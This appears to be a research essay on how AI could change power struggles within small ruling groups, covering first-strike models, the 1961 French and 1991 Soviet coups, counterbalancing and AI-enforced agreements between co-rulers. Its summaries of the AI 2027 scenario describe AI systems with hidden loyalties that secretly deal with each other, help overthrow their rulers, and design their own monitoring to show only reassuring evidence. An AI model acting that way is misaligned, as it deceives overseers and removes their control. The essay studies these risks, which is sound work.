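| 60% | 5% | He should strike whatever he expects |

In the third row, the 13% suspicion left after the weaker audit would be enough to start a fight if a colleague who had captured the system was certain to use it. The better audit would prevent the fight.

Suspicion can also feed on itself, a problem the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a ruler in the third row thinks there is a 5% chance that his colleague will attack out of ambition. That alone would not justify striking first. But if he also sees an 8% chance that his colleague is peaceful but will attack out of fear of him, the total chance of an attack is 13%, which is enough to justify striking first.

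AI could strengthen the incentive to strike first by raising *p* and lowering *d*. If one member instantly gained sole command of the security forces, his colleagues would have no means of fighting back, so *p* would be high. No armies would have to fight in the streets, so *d* could be low. By contrast, neither of Sudan's generals could win quickly, and their war was bound to destroy a great deal, but they fought anyway. The prospect of great destruction therefore does not guarantee peace when the people involved misjudge it or expect to lose their power by waiting.

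The game assumes that having everything is worth twice as much as having half. If AI made the rulers enormously rich, the second half might add very little. A ruler who valued half the spoils at 0.8 and the whole at 1 would attack a peaceful colleague only if his chance of winning was above 80%, even if a fight destroyed nothing. This is a good reason to expect less fighting over wealth, but a weaker one to expect less fighting over policy, because two rulers who want different laws cannot both get their way, however rich they are.

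The game also happens only once, whereas real co-rulers would face the same choice for as long as they shared power. If there were a 2% chance each year that one of them would panic, the chance of 50 years without a panic would be about 36%.

### When one member gains the system

In the model of elimination, three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 leave one another alone. If the strongest gains control of an AI system that adds 3 to his power, the powers become 3, 4 and 8. He then holds more than half of the total power of 15 and can expel both others without help.

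If the weakest member gained the same system instead, his power would be 6 against the others' 4 and 5, and nobody could dominate. The system would have to add more than 6 to give him a majority, but only more than 4 for the middle member and more than 2 for the strongest. A system that added 10 would give any of the three a majority. As AI takes over more of the state's work, therefore, members' prior strength matters less and custody of the system matters more.

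A foreseeable shift in power is dangerous here too, for example if everyone knows the day one member's ministry will take over the data centres. Dividing the AI system equally, so that each man gained 1, would raise their power from 3, 4 and 5 to 4, 5 and 6, which is still stable. But a single system may be much harder to divide than an army.

### Nuclear weapons in the coups of 1961 and 1991

No ruling group has fought over an AI system, but two governments have faced coups that put custody of nuclear weapons in doubt. In April 1961, four French generals in Algeria, then under French rule, rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle because they opposed his steps towards Algerian independence. France was preparing to test a nuclear device in the Algerian desert. According to RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), the generals might conceivably have ended up with the device.

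French technicians fired the device on 25 April, while the rebellion was failing. They went ahead despite bad weather that put the scientific results at risk, according to the Algerian website Cockpit DZ. It quotes the physicist Yves Rocard as saying the purpose was "to rid the site of any atomic bomb".

De Gaulle may also have wanted to make a symbolic show of authority. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) attributes this finding to a study by the French researcher Bruno Tertrais. The plotters seemed uninterested in the device or unaware of its value.

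The generals had little reason to seize the device, because they needed other officers to join them and could not use a test device on a tower to arrest a minister or hold Paris. Plotters could do both with an AI system that ran the police and the army, so they would have much more reason to seize it. De Gaulle's government could also blow up its device without losing much, whereas a ruler whose whole army depended on one AI system would find it much harder to destroy that system to keep it from a rival.

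In the Moscow coup of August 1991, the plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev, who had custody of the terminal he would use to authorise a nuclear strike. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes the episode, drawing on the Russian prosecutors' account. Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea, accompanied by the officers who carried the terminal. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the officers' communications equipment went dead. The KGB, whose chairman was one of the plotters, controlled the lines. The next day, the General Staff had the officers and the terminal brought back to Moscow.

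The plotters probably did not gain the custody that Gorbachev had lost. Tsypkin finds no evidence that Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, their figurehead, ever received a terminal. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had their own terminals, but operators in Moscow deactivated both. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed, and well-informed sources suggest that the three agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the nuclear forces.

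Some details are uncertain. Tsypkin describes Moiseyev as a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991), which had also reported this, issued a correction because nobody had established it. Tsypkin believes that safeguards in the Soviet system prevented any one leader from launching a missile. A prosecutor quoted by The Moscow Times said that all three men with briefcases could use the codes. US Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

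Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers worked and that the weakness was political. Officers who were supposed to obey only the president let the KGB cut him off, because they had learned over decades of fear not to challenge it. But such people also protected the weapons, since operators and commanders who were unsure who would win could refuse to hand over control until they knew.

If AI systems did the jobs of those operators and commanders and obeyed whoever came first in the order, nobody would be left to stall. The events of 1991 are therefore reassuring only for a system that still has human custodians. They also suggest that depriving a ruler of control is easier than acquiring it, so a divided group could end up with a system that none of its members can use.

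### A quick betrayal could leave one secure ruler

If one co-ruler can win a fight over a shared AI system quickly and with little damage, the fight may leave him as sole ruler, with a working system and no colleagues left to fear. People sometimes take comfort in the prospect of such fights because they expect a divided group to lose power soon. Syria's officers took seven years to narrow their group to one man, which gave outsiders some chance to exploit their quarrels, but a snap coup might give outsiders no such chance.

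The public might not notice the struggle. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider what happens if their committee tries to keep power permanently, perhaps after purging some members. They think the main struggle would probably end within the first year, because members with superhuman advisers could foresee how it would go. In the AI Futures Project scenario, there is no open struggle because the losers still believe they share control.

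The members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over. The chance would be higher if it included seizures of power by small groups. These are guesses, and the range is wide because little is known.

Infighting could still return power to the public if it happened early enough. In *AI 2027*, some committee members might prefer that many people share power, and could tell Congress or the press about a plot. If the committee split, no single faction would have all the AI on its side, and Congress could have real influence. Members who did not want to defend the less democratic side in public might then agree to give up some of their power.

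A split within the group may end its rule if it occurs while outside institutions, such as Congress, the courts and a human army, can still act. If it occurs after AI systems loyal to the group have replaced the army, outsiders may have little influence over who wins.

### Whether fear of betrayal deters plotters

People who foresee betrayal may refuse to join a plot. Suppose a conspirator would gain 100 from a successful coup if he kept his place afterwards, and nothing if the coup failed or the new ruler discarded him. The coup has an even chance of success, and staying out is worth 20. If he has an 80% chance of keeping his place after a successful coup, joining is worth 40, so he should join. If loyal AI will soon make him unnecessary and that chance falls to 25%, joining is worth only 12.5, so he should stay out or report the plot.

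The leader could try to reassure him, but any promise would face an extreme form of the usual commitment problem. A ruler who no longer needs allies can cheat one without worrying, as an ordinary dictator would, about how the rest will react.

This deterrent could prevent some seizures of power, but ambitious people often misjudge whom to fear, as Zinoviev and Kamenev did when they helped Stalin. Someone who thinks a takeover is coming anyway may also join the likely winner, because staying out would be no safer.

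The AI Futures Project considers whether a group is more likely to seize power than a lone individual. A larger group has more access and leaves fewer outsiders who might expose the plot, but capable AI could replace many of the accomplices a plotter used to need. Fear of betrayal would then mainly deter plots by groups, so the remaining attempts would more often come from individuals.

A lone plotter would still need to be extremely confident that the AI was loyal to him. As the AI Futures Project points out, an AI that serves him and an AI that is using him until it can take over would look the same from the outside. This might deter a cautious person, but the people most likely to attempt a takeover may not be cautious.

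Forethought is more hopeful about the effects of mutual fear. It argues that while nobody knows who will end up with control, even a very powerful leader should want safeguards against AI-enabled coups, because he could be a victim of one. That reason weakens once one leader is clearly ahead.

Fear of betrayal also does less to deter people who come to share power without joining a plot. In *AI 2027*, the executives and officials gain joint control because a government merges their companies. Such people are already in the group by the time they realise their colleagues are dangerous, and anyone who resigns leaves his share of control to those who stay.

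## Agreements between co-rulers that AI could enforce or undermine

Co-rulers who can neither trust one another nor safely resign would all gain from a deal that none of them could break, but human ruling groups have had nobody to enforce one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could enforce such a deal. People who disagree would jointly design AI systems with goals that represent all their interests, then give those systems the means to enforce the compromise, including military force. The suggestion is speculative and mainly concerns nations, but it could also apply to a junta.

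Suppose three co-rulers agree that each will control a third of the budget and that none may arrest another. They give command of the security forces to an AI system that refuses any order that would break these terms. A co-ruler who wanted more than his share would have no officers to recruit.

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine such an enforcer in one ending of *AI 2027*. An American and a Chinese AI system negotiate a treaty and design a third system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold it. Both countries gradually switch, at the same pace, to chips that can run only Consensus-1, so that neither gains by pulling out halfway. Once most chips on both sides run it, a government wanting to attack the other would first have to defeat much of its own AI.

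But the Chinese leaders' AI system was never loyal to them, and it has secretly made a different deal that Consensus-1 also enforces. About two years later, the AI systems help to overthrow the leaders.

### What such a deal would require

An agreement between co-rulers that relied on AI for enforcement would fail unless every ruler could verify the AI system, no ruler could alter it alone, and the terms covered situations nobody had foreseen.

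A promise built into an AI system reassures other people only if they can verify it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a game-theoretic study, finds that restrictions on an AI system can work as commitments, but its benchmark assumes that the other side can observe which system it faces. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such commitments run into problems when the parties cannot fully inspect the code or when somebody can change it after the inspection. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), how countries could prove to each other that their AI systems have certain properties is an open technical problem.

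One proposal is to build the checks into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof case that would hold an AI chip and a second processor. This processor would monitor what goes in and out of the chip, and could report on its use or block anything that broke a set of rules. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could set those rules.

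This hardware could show how a model was trained, but not how it would behave in a crisis. Petrie and colleagues say that a model is very hard to test reliably if its developers have trained it to hide what it can do. Co-rulers would have one advantage over rival states, which want to keep their methods secret from each other. Members of a junta could all watch the training of a system they owned together.

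Co-rulers would still have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two sides could each build a processor to the same specification and pass everything through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. They also suggest dismantling and testing about one in every thousand finished devices. Testing at that rate would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only about a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

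Aarne and Petrie assume that states would deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. Co-rulers who had handed their troops to a shared system could retaliate only through that system, which the cheater might already control. They would therefore need better verification than states do, or need to keep some forces of their own.

Some terms of an agreement are much easier to check than others. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes software that lets an AI agent act only after a small program has checked a mathematical proof that the action obeys the contract. In its example, an agent arranging a trip may spend no more than 2,000 and may book only hotels rated at least seven. The parties do not have to trust the agent or each other, but they must trust the checking software and the data it receives about the world. Rulers could write a budget limit in this form, but they would find it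 much harder to define a plot precisely enough to prohibit it this way.

The rulers could not list every future dispute either. If one of them died, for example, his seat might pass to his son, or his share might go to the survivors, which would give each ruler a motive to murder the others. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI systems could discuss a wide range of difficult cases with the rulers in advance, and store enough information about the rulers to predict what they would have wanted. But two rulers may have agreed to a vague clause because they wanted different things. The system would then have to choose between them, and each would have a reason to influence its choice.

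### How many key-holders must approve a change

To stop any one ruler from altering the system, the group could use *shared authorisation*, under which the system accepts a change only if at least *k* of its *n* key-holders approve it. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes this for the rules that govern an AI system and compares it to a majority vote in parliament.

Suppose five co-rulers each hold a key, and each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others:

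| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders are available | Holders needed to block a change | Holders the rest can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3 | 2 |

Requiring unanimity protects every member, but it fails almost a quarter of the time and gives each member a veto he can use to demand favours. A three-out-of-five rule almost always works, but it lets any three members cancel the keys of the other two.

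Whether three members would dare to do this depends partly on how many survivors must approve later changes. If a change still requires three approvals, each survivor has a veto, so all three can safely join the plot. If it requires only a majority of the survivors, two of them could then expel the third, which gives each a reason to refuse, as in the model of elimination.

Unanimity can also fail by accident. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts on this kind of system, had to cancel the results of its own election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key needed to read them (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire. It decided to repeat the election requiring only two of the three parts, which gave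 up that protection.

This kind of failure could be worse for a junta, which might lose control of its army, than for a cryptographers' association, which can vote again. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive an update every three months or so. If every update needed unanimous approval, a member with a veto over changes could also shut down the whole system by withholding approval. Aarne and Petrie consider a permanent set of basic rules that the chips could fall back on.

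The use of a key also does not prove that its owner consented. A general who arrested two colleagues could threaten them until they approved what he wanted. The system would need some safeguard against this, such as a delay before changes took effect or a secret signal that a key-holder could send when under threat. Each safeguard would make it harder to respond to a real emergency.

### The committee's rules in *AI 2027*

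The committee that controls the most powerful AI in *AI 2027* adopts two rules to protect its members from one another. The full committee must approve any change to the *Spec*, the document that describes how the AI should behave. Every member can also read everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help plotting against a colleague. The Spec also prohibits the AI from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems.

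The committee has between 10 and 20 members. If each were unavailable 5% of the time, all of them would be available at once 60% of the time with 10 members and 36% with 20. The committee could probably accept the resulting delays if it rarely changed the Spec, but an urgent correction might have to wait.

It is less clear who would enforce the rules. An AI system that followed the Spec would do much of the enforcement by refusing improper requests, but that protection would be lost if a member had secretly changed the system's loyalty. The members could look for evidence in the records, but there would be far too many for people to read. They would have to depend on AI assistants, which might share the same hidden loyalty. In the scenario's other ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call the race ending, an AI system designs much of the monitoring that is supposed to catch it and shows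 the committee only reassuring evidence.

The records would also omit conversations between members and anything that a stolen copy of the AI did elsewhere. They could even create suspicion, because a frightened member who asked the AI how to protect himself from a colleague would leave a record that looked much like the start of a plot.

In the story, outsiders help enforce agreements. Before a presidential election, the committee agrees to give both major parties the same access to the AI. Some members do this on principle, but there is also an implicit threat that somebody will expose any cheating, and Congress, the courts and the public still matter. Members of a junta that had already removed such institutions could threaten one another only with whatever force they had kept.

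### A separate AI system for each ruler

If the rulers could not agree on a shared system, each could keep his own. Dictators have long done something similar with soldiers through *counterbalancing*, which means dividing the armed forces into rival organisations under separate commanders, such as a regular army and a presidential guard.

Political scientist Erica De Bruin's book examines counterbalancing in 110 countries over a fifty-year period, according to a summary from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less common. *Preventing Coups d'état*, an article by De Bruin, reports that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

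According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the book reaches the same conclusions and adds that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no significant effect. De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. A later study, *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), supports part of that explanation, finding that dictators do more counterbalancing after a failed coup.

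De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. Rival forces mattered mainly because some of their members had a reason to resist the coup, and much less because they made it harder for plotters to coordinate. A presidential guard, for example, may fight for the ruler because it expects a successor to disband it.

This resistance can turn a coup attempt into a civil war. Most attempts do not lead to one, but De Bruin found that the risk was higher when an armed rival force was present. Matthews's *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?* treats the April 2023 fighting in Sudan as a failed coup by Hemedti. His men took the state broadcaster and attacked the presidential palace but did not capture Burhan, who could still direct the army. The RSF had about 100,000 men and its own bases, whereas most forces that rulers build to stop coups are too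 lightly armed for a long war.

If each ruler had an AI system that obeyed only him, it would resist a takeover because he told it to, even if it did not fear being disbanded, and it would not wait to see who was winning. A quick takeover would therefore be less likely to succeed, which would weaken the incentive to strike first. For example, if separate systems cut a lone attacker's chance of winning to 55% and a fight would destroy half the spoils, a ruler would expect to gain by striking only if he were more than 90% sure that his colleague was about to strike.

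But the balance might not last, because one ruler could improve his system faster than the others, and they would have to act before he was too far ahead. Any plan to merge the systems would raise the same problem as the plan to merge the RSF into Sudan's army. Separate systems might also share a flaw or a hidden loyalty if the same company had trained them. If the systems were as independent as those in *AI 2027*, they could make a deal with each other at their rulers' expense.

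### What depends on verification

If rulers could reliably verify a shared AI system, a very small group could last longer than any in history. Venice needed hundreds of nobles to enforce its rules, and the arrangements in China and Saudi Arabia failed after the people who upheld them died. An AI could enforce the rules for a group of five and would not age. Foreign enemies and mistakes in the original design would still be dangerous, but the members would have much less reason to fear one another, and outsiders would have fewer splits to exploit.

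Weak verification could leave the rulers worse off than having no deal. Each would have given up his own guards for a promise he could not check, and might suspect that a colleague had taken control of the AI system whenever it made an odd decision. Keeping separate forces would be safer until verification improved, though it would preserve the risk of civil war.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and become more stable as the technology improved. This would let rulers test an enforcer on small matters first, such as dividing the budget. But if the deal had a fixed end date, each ruler would start preparing for a fight as that date approached. They would also have to agree to the deal before any of them was clearly ahead.

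The technology could serve constitutional governments as well as small groups. A constitutional government could give keys to its courts, legislature and opposition, so that a president could not change the army's AI alone. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people could protect an institution from every source of change except those they endorse, such as democratic votes. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Dividing military AI in this way is a form of counterbalancing and could carry some of the risks that De Bruin found, but voters could replace the people who held the keys.
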